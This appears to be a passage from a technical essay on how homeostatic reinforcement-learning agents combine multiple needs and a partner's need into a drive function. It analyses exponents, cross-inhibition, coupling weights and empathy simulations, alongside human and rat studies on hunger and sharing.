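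A large but finite n avoids the exact ties. The agent prefers deviations of 4 and 1 to deviations of 4 and 3 at any positive n, while the two pairs tie under the maximum. But the incentive to reduce the smaller deviation can become tiny. With n = m = 10, a hunger of 4 and a thirst of 3, a unit of food reduces the drive by 0.81 and a unit of water by only 0.02. Even a small penalty for walking to the water would keep the agent from drinking.

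Researchers who train agents on several objectives at once have tried to smooth the same kind of rule. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) discusses the MaxMin objective, which ranks policies by their lowest score on any objective, and smooth versions of both MaxMin and its opposite, MaxMax. The smooth MaxMax averages the scores, weighting each score x in proportion to e^(αx), so a larger α brings the average closer to the highest score.

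The formula is meant for comparing policies, and a designer should be careful about using it as a drive function. With α = 1, a hunger of 4 and no thirst, the smooth maximum of the two deviations is 3.93. If thirst rises to 1, the smooth maximum falls to 3.86, because the new small deviation pulls down the average. The agent would then earn a reward for becoming thirsty. The power formula never rewards a growing deviation, since it rises with every deviation at any positive n and m.

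The ranking of policies can also depend on whether the designer picks out the worst need at each moment or over a whole lifetime. Suppose one policy leaves the agent with a hunger of 4 and no thirst on odd days, and the reverse on even days, while another keeps both at 3 every day. Each need averages 2 under the alternating policy, so that policy is better than the steady one under a rule that averages each need over time before taking the worst. A drive function that takes the worst need each day gives the alternating policy a 4 and the steady one a 3, which makes the steady policy better.

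### What the outer exponent changes

Taking the mth root of two positive numbers never changes their order, so m can't alter the ranking of outcomes that are certain and take one step. At n = 2, the sums after choosing food or water were 18 and 18.25, respectively. At m = 2, the drives are 4.24 and 4.27, and food still ranks first.

The value of m matters once the agent averages drives, adds them up or compares them with something else. The agent averages drives when it evaluates gambles, and n/m sets its attitude to risk. It adds them up when it evaluates plans. Suppose n = 2 and a hungry agent can choose between a steady plan, with a deficit of 3 on each of the next two days, and an uneven plan, with no deficit on the first day and 5 on the second. With m = 1, the drives add up to 18 for the steady plan and 25 for the uneven one, so the agent chooses the steady plan. With m = 2, they add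 up to 6 and 5, so it chooses the uneven one. Discounting the second day by a factor of 0.9 doesn't change either choice.

When an action carries a penalty from outside the drive function, the agent has to weigh that penalty against the reduction in drive. Laurencon and colleagues describe an agent, built by Yoshida and colleagues in 2021, whose total reward combines the reward from homeostasis with a penalty based on proprioception, the sense of the body's own position and movement. Any such penalty has to be on the same scale as the drive. For an agent with a hunger of 4, reducing thirst from 3 to 2 at n = 2 is worth 5 when m = 1 but only 0.53 when m = 2. If this requires a walk with a penalty of 1, the walk is worth taking only when m = 1. If a designer changes m without adjusting the penalties, the agent may stop moving.

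### Why hunger can make water less rewarding

Rescaling the cost doesn't remove every effect of m, because m also controls cross-inhibition, in which a larger deviation in one need lowers the reward for relieving another. Write S for the sum inside the brackets, so that D = S^(1/m). The reward for a small amount of water is proportional to the slope of the drive with respect to the water deviation:

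∂D/∂d_water = (n/m) a_water d_water^(n−1) S^(1/m − 1)

To see how hunger affects this reward, differentiate again with respect to the food deviation:

∂²D/(∂d_food ∂d_water) = (n²/m)(1/m − 1) a_food a_water (d_food d_water)^(n−1) S^(1/m − 2)

The sign of the product depends only on 1/m − 1, because every other factor is positive. It is negative when m is above 1, zero when m equals 1 and positive when m is below 1. Cross-inhibition therefore requires m above 1, and n does not affect its direction. The table shows the reward for reducing thirst from 3 to 2 at n = 2.

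| Outer exponent m | Reward with no hunger | Reward with a hunger of 4 | Hungry reward as a share of the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65 | 225 | 3.46 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.38 |

At m = 2, an agent that faces a penalty of 0.6 for walking to water will go and drink when it isn't hungry but stay put when it is hungry. At m = 1, it values the water equally whether or not it is hungry, so no fixed penalty can make its choice depend on hunger.

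Keramati and Gutkin compare this to complementary goods in economics, such as cake and coffee, each of which is worth more when the other is available. With the Euclidean drive, for example, an agent with a hunger of 4 and a thirst of 3 gets a reward of 2 for fully relieving only its hunger, 1 for fully relieving only its thirst, and 5 for fully relieving both.

Cross-inhibition weakens penalties too. Laurencon and colleagues find that, with the Euclidean drive, once an agent has passed its set point for one resource, a larger deviation in another need reduces the punishment for consuming more. An agent at its food set point that eats 1 unit too many incurs a penalty of 1 if it isn't thirsty, but only 0.16 if its thirst is 3. This could matter for very palatable food, which Keramati and Gutkin model by adding a fixed bonus to the reward regardless of the drive. With a bonus of 0.5, the agent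 refuses the extra unit when it isn't thirsty and eats it when its thirst is 3.

Cross-inhibition does not affect the agent's choice between food and water, because the factor S^(1/m − 1) appears in the reward for both and cancels out of the exchange rate. An experimenter could estimate m by measuring how hard an animal works for water at different levels of hunger, but would have to offer it a choice between food and water to estimate n.

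Under the surprise interpretation, m also determines whether deviations in different needs are statistically independent. They are independent at m = 1, because e^(−D) is then a product with one factor for each need. When m is above 1, large deviations tend to occur together. With n = m = 2, a state with a thirst of 2 is 14 per cent as probable as one with no thirst if the animal isn't hungry, but 62 per cent as probable if its hunger is 4. Thirst adds less surprise when the animal is already hungry, so relieving it reduces surprise by less. The bell curve that gives the inverse-variance weights has m = 1, so a designer who adopts it loses cross-inhibition.

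### Which published condition is right

Keramati and Gutkin want their drive function to have four properties. A larger meal should bring more reward, food should be more rewarding to a hungrier animal, an unrelated need should make food less rewarding, and the animal should be averse to risk. Below the set point, a larger meal brings more reward for any positive exponents, but an unrelated need makes food less rewarding only if m is above 1.

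The other two both depend on the drive's second derivative, so they share the condition already derived for risk aversion, (n/m − 1) s^n + (n − 1) c > 0, where s is the food deficit and c the sum of the other terms. Meeting it in every state takes n > m and an n of at least 1. Together with cross-inhibition, this gives n > m > 1, which is the condition in the 2014 paper. (The same paper prints the inequality for cross-inhibition with the wrong sign, although its text describes the effect correctly.)

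The 2011 paper requires m > n > 2, where n is the exponent inside the sum and m is the root. If n = 3 and m = 4, which meets this condition, an agent that is only hungry has a drive of d^0.75. One unit of food is then worth 0.52 at a deficit of 5 and 0.68 at a deficit of 2, so the hungrier agent values food less. If the agent is also thirsty, growing hunger does make food more rewarding, but only while hunger is less than twice thirst. This property therefore fails when hunger far exceeds the other needs, as it would in a starving animal. Swapping m and n in the 2011 condition would fix the problem, though the condition would still require larger exponents than the four properties need.

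Yoshida and colleagues' condition appears to match the 2014 version, although they write it as m > n > 1, like the 2011 one. Their formula seems to use m for the exponent inside the sum and n for the outer root, so in Keramati and Gutkin's letters the condition is n > m > 1. This reading also fits Yoshida and colleagues' claim that all four properties follow, since two of them would otherwise fail in an agent with a single need. It puts the curvature above 1, which makes their agents averse to risk even when hunger is their only need and makes a loss outweigh an equal gain, as the paper claims.

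A reviewer of the 2014 paper suggested describing both exponents as greater than 2. That condition isn't enough either, because n = 3 and m = 4 satisfy it.

| Exponents | Does hunger make food more rewarding? | Does thirst make food less rewarding? |
|---|---|---|
| n = 1, m = 1 | No | No |
| n = 2, m = 1 | Yes | No |
| n = 2, m = 2 | Only if another need is unmet | Yes |
| n = 3, m = 2 | Yes | Yes |
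| n = 3, m = 4 | Only while hunger is less than twice thirst | Yes |

The 2014 paper calls the case m = n = 1 Euclidean, but the table shows that a designer who relied on this and set both exponents to 1 would get neither cross-inhibition nor the effect of hunger. The true Euclidean drive, with both exponents at 2, has cross-inhibition but is on the boundary for the effect of hunger. If the agent has no other need, a unit of food is worth exactly 1 at a hunger of 5 and at a hunger of 2. With a thirst of 3, it is worth 0.83 at a hunger of 5 and 0.44 at a hunger of 2. Laurencon and colleagues describe food as more rewarding when the agent's need for it is greater, but for their Euclidean drive that is true only when the agent also has another need.

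### What hungry and thirsty animals do

Keramati and Gutkin's 2011 paper takes its behavioural evidence for cross-inhibition from a 2002 review by Dickinson and Balleine. Severe thirst weakens both animals' reactions to cues that predict food and their learned actions for getting it, during training and after the food stops coming. Food deprivation suppresses responses for water in the same way. Calcium deficiency reduces the appetite for phosphorus, and hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

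These results show that needs interact, but they don't establish that m is above 1. Eating dry food can make an animal thirstier. Suppose n = 2 and m = 1, so that the drive function has no cross-inhibition, and a meal reduces hunger from 4 to 3 while adding 0.5 to thirst. The meal reduces drive by 6.75 for an animal with no thirst, but by only 3.75 for an animal with a thirst of 3, because the same half unit of thirst raises drive more when the animal is already thirsty. An experimenter who saw only the animal's weaker interest in food could not distinguish this effect from cross-inhibition. A better test would use food with enough water to leave thirst unchanged.

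The same caution applies to water and salt. Yoshida and colleagues write that researchers have observed competition between needs and successfully modelled it with homeostatic reinforcement learning. They cite Uchida and colleagues on sodium appetite and Ozawa and colleagues on how water and sodium balance affects the brain's dopamine system. Drinking salty water changes both balances at once, so part of the competition may come from the drink rather than the exponents.

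Sex is a weaker example. Keramati and Gutkin say that nobody plays chess or looks for sex on an empty stomach, but they also limit the theory to rewards that have a regulatory system. If chess has no set point and brings a fixed reward, no choice of m will make hunger reduce that reward. A hungry person may still stop playing, because food has become worth more than the game.

Hunger sometimes has the opposite effect and makes animals work harder for everything, which Hull called generalized drive. Keramati and Gutkin attribute this to habits, which store the value of an action but not what the action produces. When the animal's state changes, the habit system lacks the information to update only the relevant values. They suggest that it multiplies all of them by the ratio of the new drive to the old one. For example, an animal might learn to press a lever for water with a thirst of 3 and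 no hunger, then develop a hunger of 4 as well. Its Euclidean drive would rise from 3 to 5, and the habit system would value the lever 1.67 times as much. Without habit, the drive function would reduce the reward for a unit of water from 1 to 0.53. A test of cross-inhibition could therefore give either result, depending on how far the animal is acting from habit.

### Simulations that combine needs in different ways

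Few simulations directly compare rules for combining needs, and the nearest evidence comes from agents with several objectives. In *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022) designed functions that give extra weight to the objectives on which an agent is doing badly, without ignoring the others. The most successful was "split-function exp-log loss aversion", which applies an exponential curve to losses and a logarithmic curve to gains. Agents using it learned faster than agents using an existing threshold-based method on three of the four tasks.

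Under an exponential curve, the exchange rate between needs depends on the difference between their deficits, not on the ratio as it does under a power. If each need contributes e^d to the sum, a little food is worth e^(d_food − d_water) times as much as a little water. That is 2.72 times as much when the food and water deficits are 4 and 3, and also when they are 40 and 39. With a power of n = 4, the figures are 2.37 and 1.08. Units are also harder to deal with under an exponential, because changing them alters the curve's shape in a way that no need weight can undo. Smith and colleagues tested their functions against a threshold method, not against different values of n, so their results support giving extra weight to the worst objective but don't show how much.

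*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), by Dulberg and colleagues, compared a standard agent, which learns a single value for each action covering all its needs, with a modular agent, which has a separate learner for each need. The modular agent's learners compete to choose the next action. In simulations, modular agents were much better at keeping a set of internal variables near their set points. The paper attributes part of the benefit to the exploration that the modular design encourages.

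The result bears on the choice of m, although it gives little evidence about which exponents are best, since a standard agent and a modular one could use the same drive function. At m = 1, the total reward is the sum of a separate reward for each need, so a module that tracks only thirst can calculate its own share. With m above 1, the reward for drinking also depends on hunger, so the thirst module would have to track hunger too. A designer must either give up this simple division of work to get cross-inhibition in the reward, or let the needs compete only when the agent chooses what to do.

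## Ways to add a partner's need to the drive function

To include a partner's need in an agent's drive, the designer has to decide where in the formula that need goes. Suppose each agent has a single need, food. Let x be an agent's energy level minus its set point, so that a deficit is negative and a surplus positive, and let d be the absolute value of x. Three forms are possible, each with a coupling weight w on the partner.

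Added drives: D = D_self + w D_partner

Shared root: D = (d_self^n + w d_partner^n)^(1/m)

Blended states: D = |(x_self + w x_partner)/(1 + w)|^p

The added-drives form computes each body's drive separately and adds the two. The shared-root form treats the partner's deviation as another of the agent's own needs. The blended-states form averages the two energy levels and measures how far the average is from the set point.

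### Blending lets a surplus hide a deficit

The blended form averages the two deviations before removing their signs, so a surplus in one body cancels a deficit in the other. At w = 1, an agent's deviation of +0.4 and a partner's of −0.4 average 0, so the agent has no drive at any curvature. If the agent added the two squared deviations instead, its drive would be 0.32.

The agent can also cancel its partner's hunger in the average by eating. Suppose the agent is at its set point and its partner is at −0.4, which makes the average −0.2. A meal of 0.1 moves the average to −0.15, whichever of them eats it. If the agent eats four meals, it ends up at +0.4 and its drive is zero, although its partner has had nothing. When w is below 1, the agent's own meals move the average further than its partner's do, so it prefers to eat every meal itself until the average reaches the set point. As the partner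 continues to burn energy, the agent eats more to compensate. This cancellation can also harm the agent, because a hungry agent next to an equally overfed partner has no reason to eat.

When the agent and its partner are both in deficit, their deficits don't cancel, but a curvature above 1 gives a hungry agent more incentive to help than a sated one. With p = 2 and w = 1, reducing the partner's deficit from 3 to 2 lowers the agent's drive by 1.25 if the agent is sated and by 3.25 if its own deficit is 4.

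Averaging the deviations instead of the energy levels prevents the cancellation, because deviations are never negative. Apart from a constant factor, the drive is then (d_self + w d_partner)^p, which is a shared root with n = 1 and m = 1/p. At p = 2, m is 0.5, so the agent's hunger still increases the reward for helping.

### How an outside cost separates the other two forms

Adding the partner's drive to the agent's own can lead to different choices than combining both agents' deficits under one root when helping carries a fixed penalty outside the drive function, such as one for effort. Suppose n = m = 2 and w = 1, and the agent can reduce its partner's deficit from 3 to 2 for a penalty of 0.7.

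| Agent's own deficit | Reward with added drives | Reward with a shared root | Choice with added drives | Choice with a shared root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | Help | Help |
| 2 | 1 | 0.78 | Help | Help |
| 4 | 1 | 0.53 | Help | Refuse |
| 8 | 1 | 0.30 | Help | Refuse |

If the partner's drive is added to the agent's own, the agent's deficit contributes the same amount before and after it helps, so it doesn't affect the reward. If the two deficits are instead combined under a shared root, helping lowers the drive of an agent with a deficit of 4 from 5 to 4.47, which is too little to make helping worthwhile. The agent refuses once its own deficit exceeds about 2.5. This is a form of cross-inhibition, in which the agent's own hunger reduces the reward for relieving its partner's hunger, as it would for relieving thirst, so it requires m above 1.

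When m = 1, both forms reduce to d_self^n + w d_partner^n. With a shared root and m below 1, the agent's hunger makes helping more rewarding rather than less.

The same weight also has a different effect in each form. For a sated agent, a weight of w inside the root multiplies the partner's drive by w^(1/m), so at m = 2 a weight of 0.5 inside the root has the same effect as a weight of 0.71 outside it. To keep a sated agent's behavior the same after moving the weight inside the root, a designer would need to replace w with w^m, which is 0.25 in this example.

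A shared root with m above 1 also makes the agent's own food less rewarding when its partner is in need. With n = m = 2 and w = 1, an agent that reduces its own deficit from 4 to 3 receives a reward of 1 if its partner is sated, but only 0.33 if its partner has a deficit of 10. If walking to the food carries a penalty of 0.5, the agent with the starving partner stays where it is and goes hungry, even if it cannot help. Adding the two agents' separate drives instead gives a reward of 1 for the meal in both cases.

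### Giving away food is a different test

Even without a shared root, the agent's hunger can suppress helping if the help uses up food the agent needs. With n = 2, m = 1 and w = 1, the two forms are identical, and giving a unit of food to a partner with a deficit of 3 lowers the partner's drive by 5. If the agent has no deficit, giving up the unit raises its own drive by 1, so it gives. If its deficit is 4, giving up the unit raises its drive by 9, so it refuses.

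With added drives, this effect requires a curvature above 1. With a shared root, it requires n above 1, whatever the value of m.

An experiment in which hungry animals share less food therefore can't distinguish the two forms. Distinguishing them would require showing that hunger makes an animal less willing to spend something other than food, such as effort, time or money, on helping.

### Three tasks and four conditions

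The main simulations of coupled agents appear in two papers by Yoshida and Man. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), a workshop paper, reports three tasks. Their 2025 preprint repeats these tasks and adds a study of agents that learn to read each other's outward signs of need.

The first task imitates experiments in which brown capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food, and the other, the Partner, cannot act. Each has an energy state of High or Low. At every step the Possessor either eats, which sets its own state to High, or passes the food, which sets the Partner's to High. An agent that does not get food falls from High to Low with probability 0.1 and stays there until fed. The episode ends after 2,000 steps, or earlier if either agent spends ten steps in a row in Low.

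The drive in this task is the negative logarithm of a state's desirability. Desirability is 0.95 for High and 0.05 for Low, so the drive is 0.05 in High and 3.00 in Low. Yoshida and Man trained the Possessor under four conditions, with 20 runs of each.

| Condition | Does the Possessor observe the Partner's energy? | Does its drive include the Partner's drive? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Cognitive | Yes | No |
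| Affective | No | Yes, with w = 0.5 |
| Full | Yes | Yes, with w = 0.5 |

Without coupling, the Possessor rarely passed food and episodes stayed short, whether or not it could observe the Partner. In both coupled conditions, it kept itself and the Partner alive for long episodes.

The Partner's starvation also ends the episode for the Possessor, but an early stop scores the same as staying in the final state forever. A Possessor in High when the episode ends therefore loses nothing, which explains the uncoupled result.

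Coupled Possessors that couldn't observe the Partner passed food very often. Yoshida and Man suggest that the Possessor was oversupplying its Partner to be safe, and a short calculation supports this. If L is the difference in drive between Low and High, each pass raises the Possessor's expected drive by 0.1L, because it has a 10 per cent chance of spending the next step in Low. On the steps after a pass, the chance that the Partner is in Low is 0, then 0.1, then 0.19, and the Partner's drive counts at half weight. If the Possessor passes on every second step, the average increase in drive is (0.1 + 0.05)/2 = 0.075L per step. If it passes on every third step, the increase is (0.1 + 0.145)/3 = 0.082L. Ignoring discounting, its best policy is therefore to alternate between eating and passing.

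A Possessor that can observe its Partner does best by passing only when it is in High and the Partner is in Low. Over 1,000 steps, it would make about 90 passes to a Partner in Low, compared with 50 by a Possessor that cannot observe. Yoshida and Man found a difference in the same direction. However, the Partner would be in Low 5 per cent of the time with the Possessor that cannot observe, and 9 per cent with the one that can. Keeping the Partner out of Low more often would leave the Possessor that cannot observe in Low itself about 5 per cent of the time, instead of 1 per cent.

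The second task takes place on a row of five positions, with food at the right end and the Partner stuck at the left. Energy is now a continuous variable with a set point of 0. It falls by 0.003 at each step and rises by 0.1 with each meal, and the drive is the squared deviation from the set point. The episode ends if either agent's energy leaves the range from −1 to 1. The Possessor can eat the food or carry it to the Partner. Again, only the coupled Possessors learned to deliver food.

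The Partner's drive varied widely when the Possessor was coupled but unable to observe it. Yoshida and Man suggest that this Possessor fed its Partner indiscriminately, and they show that the Partner received food at many energy levels. A meal lowers the Partner's squared deviation by 0.09 when its energy level is −0.5, but raises it by 0.01 when the Partner is already at the set point.

Yoshida and Man report survival times for a later version of this task, in which the Possessor used a learned decoder to infer the Partner's energy from its outward expressions. With a trained decoder, pairs lasted about 350 steps in the cognitive condition, 2,150 in the affective condition and 2,600 to 2,800 in the full condition. A Partner that starts at its set point and never eats reaches −1 after about 333 steps, so the 350 steps in the cognitive condition are what one would expect if the Possessor gave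 almost no help.

Helping takes little time in this task. Each agent needs one meal about every 33 steps. The Possessor takes two steps to feed itself and ten to fetch food for the Partner, deliver it and return. It can meet both needs in 12 of every 33 or so steps, so it rarely has to choose between them.

In the third task, both agents move around a two-dimensional field and can find, eat and share food. Each agent's energy falls by 0.001 per step. An agent whose energy drops below −0.7 can't move, and the episode ends if either agent's energy falls below −1. While both can move, each also has a 0.0005 chance per step of an accident that drops its energy to −0.7 and immobilizes it. Its partner therefore has about 300 steps to save it.

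A piece of food restores 0.3 units of energy in Yoshida and Man's 2024 description and 0.1 in the 2025 one. After an accident, the smaller amount would let the victim move for about 100 steps before it needed more food. In both papers, agents learned to help only when they were coupled, even though any agent might later need rescue.

### Which form the simulations used

The equation in both papers adds the Partner's weighted drive to the Possessor's. The Possessor's own energy level doesn't change when the Partner gets hungry, and a surplus in one can't cancel a deficit in the other. If the Possessor is at +0.4 and the Partner at −0.4 in the second task, the equation gives 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.24. Both papers describe the agent's internal state as "coupled" to its partner's, and a programmer who took that to mean an equal average of the two states would get zero.

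The results aren't evidence for added drives over a shared root, however, because the simulations only compare coupling at w = 0.5 with no coupling. With one need per agent and a squared deviation, n is 2 and m is 1, so the two forms are identical. Adding negative logarithms in the first task likewise leaves no outer root through which the Possessor's hunger could reduce the reward for helping. Comparing the two forms would require m above 1 and a penalty for helping that comes from outside the drive.

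### Does hunger make people less generous?

If the partner's need and the helper's own need are under the same root, and m is above 1, the model predicts that a hungry person will give up less money or time for others than a sated person will. With n = m = 2 and w = 1, a small amount of help is worth 29 per cent less to a helper who is as hungry as the person being helped than to a sated helper.

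*Acute hunger does not always undermine prosociality* (Häusser, Stahlecker and colleagues, 2019) reports four studies on German students, with 795 participants in total. In the two laboratory experiments, everyone fasted overnight and then a randomly chosen half ate before the tasks. The third study measured students' hunger during a lecture. The fourth recruited 363 people outside a cafeteria, before or after lunch. On a scale from 0 to 10, average hunger was 7.7 among those recruited before lunch and 1.8 among those recruited after.

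The fourth study is the most relevant because it measured gifts of time, money and food. Participants said whether they would take part in a future study without pay. They also played a dictator game, in which some divided 6 euros and others divided ten packs of nuts with an anonymous stranger who had no say in the split.

| Measure | Before lunch | After lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to volunteer | 45% | 47% |
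| Minutes offered by those willing | 45 | 40 |
| Money given, out of €6 | €2.60 | €2.67 |
| Packs of nuts given, out of 10 | 5.19 | 5.39 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The laboratory experiments also found no significant effects after correction for multiple tests. In one, hungry participants contributed slightly more to a common pool than those who had eaten (€4.52 of €8, against €3.74), and in the other they contributed slightly less (€5.73 of €10, against €6.04).

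Häusser and colleagues then pooled the results. In tasks where the other person couldn't respond, hunger reduced generosity by 0.108 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.001 to 0.216). In tasks where the outcome also depended on what others did, the estimate was −0.076, in the opposite direction (−0.296 to 0.143). By their criterion, 7 of 12 Bayesian tests gave at least moderate evidence that hunger had no effect.

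Most people expect hunger to have a much larger effect on giving. Häusser and colleagues told 197 other people how much the participants had given after lunch, then asked them to guess the amount given before lunch. The average guess was €1.96, while the true figure was €2.60.

These results suggest that ordinary hunger doesn't strongly suppress generosity, but they are a weak test of the shared root, whose predictions depend on the recipient's need. Participants didn't know that need, and those waiting for lunch may have assumed that the stranger was hungry too. If both people's deficits rise in the same proportion, then under either power-law form a little food for the stranger keeps the same value relative to the same amount for oneself. Also, none of the participants were starving, and many may have followed a norm of splitting things roughly equally, which their hunger would not affect.

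Häusser and colleagues describe one earlier experiment in which food deprivation reduced people's intention to donate to charity, and others that found no significant effect of hunger or blood sugar on giving. *Objective Physiological Measurements but Not Subjective Reports Moderate the Effect of Hunger* reports that both very hungry and very full people rejected more unfair offers than moderately hungry people. Rejecting an offer isn't a way of helping, but the result suggests that hunger may not change social behaviour steadily in one direction.

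### Hungry rats and their partners

Experimenters can control hunger more tightly in rats, but researchers disagree about whether rats share food at all. In a 2011 experiment by Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues, a well-fed rat could open two containers, one holding five chocolate chips and the other a trapped rat. On average, the free rats ate 70 per cent of the chocolate, compared with 96 per cent when the second container was empty. The researchers interpreted this as altruistic sharing.

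In *Failure to Find Altruistic Food Sharing in Rats*, Wan, Kirkman and colleagues (2021) repeatedly gave three rats a choice between a lever that delivered sugar pellets and one that released a cagemate for 30 seconds. They also varied the rats' access to food outside the sessions. A rat shared food if it produced pellets and then released the cagemate before eating them all. The rats typically shared about one pellet per session, whether or not their access to food was restricted. Wan and colleagues report that the rats shared 1 per cent of their food rewards, although their averages of 47 shared out of 2,171 give about 2 per cent. The rats shared so little when well fed that hunger could hardly have reduced sharing further.

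The number of releases may be more informative. Hungry rats pressed the food lever far more often, but Wan and colleagues found no consistent change in how often the rats released their cagemate. If rats release a cagemate to relieve its distress, hunger should make them do it less under a shared root with m above 1, and should make no difference if the drives are added. But Wan and colleagues think rats probably open the door because they want company. The study also had only three subjects, and the restricted-food conditions always came first.

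Other researchers are more willing to say that rats share. The review *The social life of Norway rats (Rattus norvegicus)* cites several experiments in which rats spontaneously shared food they could have eaten alone. In *Rats prefer mutual rewards in a prosocial choice task*, mildly food-restricted rats could choose a reward for themselves or one for both themselves and a partner. They chose the reward for both more often with a real partner than with a toy rat, according to *Exploring rodent prosociality* (Charron, Talbot and Plamondon, 2025). Mild hunger evidently doesn't stop rats from benefiting a partner when they lose no food by doing so, although the experiment had no sated group for comparison.

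Hunger has its clearest effect in a game where the rat that cooperates also gets food. Viana, Gordo and colleagues (2010), in *Cognitive and Motivational Requirements for the Emergence of Cooperation*, had rats play repeatedly against an opponent that copied their previous move. A rat received 4 food pellets for mutual cooperation and 6 for exploiting a cooperative opponent. Five sated rats cooperated on 58 per cent of trials, and food-deprived rats cooperated less often.

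Hunger may have made the rats less patient rather than less concerned about their opponents, because cooperation brought more food over time while defection could bring more at once. Food restriction also doesn't always prevent cooperation. *High mutual cooperation rates in rats learning reciprocal altruism* reports frequent cooperation in a similar game among rats kept at 90 to 95 per cent of their normal weight.

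A better test would vary the hunger of a donor that must work to help its partner. *Reciprocal cooperation between unrelated rats depends on cost to donor* (Schneeberger, Dietz and Taborsky, 2012) provides part of the method. In the first experiment, 14 rats could pull a tray that delivered an oat flake to a partner, and they pulled less often as the resistance rose from 1 to 5 newtons. In the second, hungry partners received more help if they were light than if they were heavy. The study varied the partner's hunger but not the donor's.

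In *Assessment of help value affects reciprocation in Norway rats*, Enghelhardt, Paulsson and Taborsky (2023) deprived the future donors of food only before those rats received help. One or two days later, after the rats had had free access to food, the researchers tested whether they would return the help.

An experimenter could instead make the donor hungry when it pulls and find the highest resistance it will accept. That resistance should fall as the donor gets hungrier with a shared root and m above 1, but stay the same with added drives, as long as pulling burns too little energy to matter. The experimenter would also have to rule out reciprocity, because a hungry rat has more to gain from a partner that helps it in return.

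## How the weight and the exponent together set the price of helping

When an agent helps by handing over food, its loss depends on how hungry it is. The coupling weight w and the curvature together determine how hungry its partner must be before the agent hands the food over. At w = 0.5, the partner counts half as much as the agent, and at a curvature of exactly 2 it must be twice as hungry as the agent to get the food. At other curvatures, an agent with the same weight can share almost evenly or share nothing until it is full.

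### The threshold ratio

With added drives and one need each, the helper's drive is D = d_self^p + w d_partner^p. The helper holds a small amount of food, e, and can eat it or pass it on. Eating lowers D by about p d_self^(p−1) e. Passing lowers it by about w p d_partner^(p−1) e. Passing therefore brings more reward when

w d_partner^(p−1) > d_self^(p−1)

For p above 1, this rearranges to

d_partner/d_self > w^(−1/(p−1))

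The right-hand side is the threshold ratio. The partner's deficit must be this many times the agent's own before the agent gives the food away.

| Coupling weight w | p = 1.5 | p = 2 | p = 3 | p = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 3.16 | 2.15 |
| 0.25 | 16 | 4 | 2.00 | 1.59 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.26 |
| 0.9 | 1.23 | 1.11 | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.79 |

An agent with w = 0.25 and p = 4 gives sooner than one with w = 0.5 and p = 2, although its weight on the partner is half as large. How altruistic an agent is therefore depends on both w and p. The weight w sets how much a little food for the partner is worth, relative to the same food for the agent, when the two are equally hungry. The exponent p sets how fast a gap in hunger overrides that preference.

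As p falls towards 1 with w below 1, the ratio of the partner's deficit to the agent's own that is needed for the agent to pass food grows without limit. At w = 0.5 and p = 1.1, it is 1,024. At p = 1, every unit of deficit counts the same however large the deficit is, so no level of need in the partner is enough, and the agent eats until it reaches its set point. When p is below 1, the inequality reverses. With p = 0.75 and w = 0.5, the agent passes food only if the partner's deficit is less than a sixteenth of its own, so it feeds a nearly full partner and ignores a starving one. An agent built to the condition printed in Keramati and Gutkin's 2011 paper, with m greater than n, would behave this way.

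Raising p can make an agent less generous. When w is above 1, the threshold ratio is below 1, and raising p pushes it up towards 1. At very high p, agents with quite different weights all feed whichever of the two is hungrier.

A designer who wants a particular threshold ratio R can solve for the weight:

w = R^(−(p−1))

For a threshold ratio of 2, the weight w should be 0.71 at p = 1.5, 0.5 at p = 2, 0.25 at p = 3 and 0.125 at p = 4. Someone who raises p from 2 to 4 to make an agent more cautious about gambles, but leaves w at 0.5, also cuts the threshold ratio from 2 to 1.26, perhaps unintentionally.

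If food keeps arriving in small amounts, the agent gives it to its partner whenever the partner's deficit is more than R times its own, and otherwise eats it, until the partner's deficit settles at R times its own. The agent's deficit is then 1/(1 + R) of the pair's total, which is a third at R = 2 and 44 per cent at R = 1.26.

When p is above 1, a sated agent will give some food to a partner in deficit at any positive weight, because its own drive is flat at the set point and giving away the first bit of food barely raises it. With p = 2 and w = 0.01, an agent at its set point gives food to a partner with a deficit of 5, but stops when its own deficit reaches about 0.05. An experiment with a well-fed donor can therefore show little more than that w isn't zero.

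If both deficits share a root, m drops out of the formula, as it does in the choice between food and water, and the threshold ratio becomes w^(−1/(n−1)). With n = m = 2 and w = 0.5, an agent with a shared root starts giving at a ratio of 2. If the drives are added instead, each has a curvature of 1 at the same values, and a hungry agent never gives.

### The ratio in Yoshida and Man's tasks

In the grid task of Yoshida and Man, where the Possessor can eat food or carry it to a trapped Partner, the drive is the squared deviation and w is 0.5, so the ratio for a small amount of food is 2. But a meal there is worth 0.1, which isn't very small. For a meal of size k, the Possessor does better by passing when

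w [d_partner² − (d_partner − k)²] > d_self² − (d_self − k)²

The squares cancel and leave w(2 d_partner − k) > 2 d_self − k. With w = 0.5 and k = 0.1, the Possessor passes when

d_partner > 2 d_self − 0.05

A Possessor with a deficit of 0.3 gives once its Partner's deficit exceeds 0.55. If its own deficit is above 0.525, the Partner's would have to be more than 1, which is the point at which the episode ends. On this calculation, a Possessor just over halfway to its own limit eats while its Partner starves. (There is also the option of holding on to the food. A meal of 0.1 helps only a body that is more than 0.05 short, so a Possessor with a very small deficit should not press food on a Partner that is nearly full.)

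The calculation covers a single choice and leaves out the walk, the discounting of later rewards and the chance to fetch more food. The Possessor has time to feed both bodies, so it would seldom face this choice, and the long survival of coupled pairs doesn't show where their threshold lies.

In the food-sharing task, curvature makes no difference. Energy is either High or Low, so changing the curvature only changes the gap in drive between those two levels. The gap is the same for both agents and cancels from the comparison. That leaves the 0.1 chance per step that an agent in High will fall to Low if it doesn't eat. Looking one step ahead gives these switching points.

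| Possessor | Partner | Possessor passes food if w exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 0.1 |
| High | High | 1 |
| Low | Low | 1 |
| Low | High | 10 |

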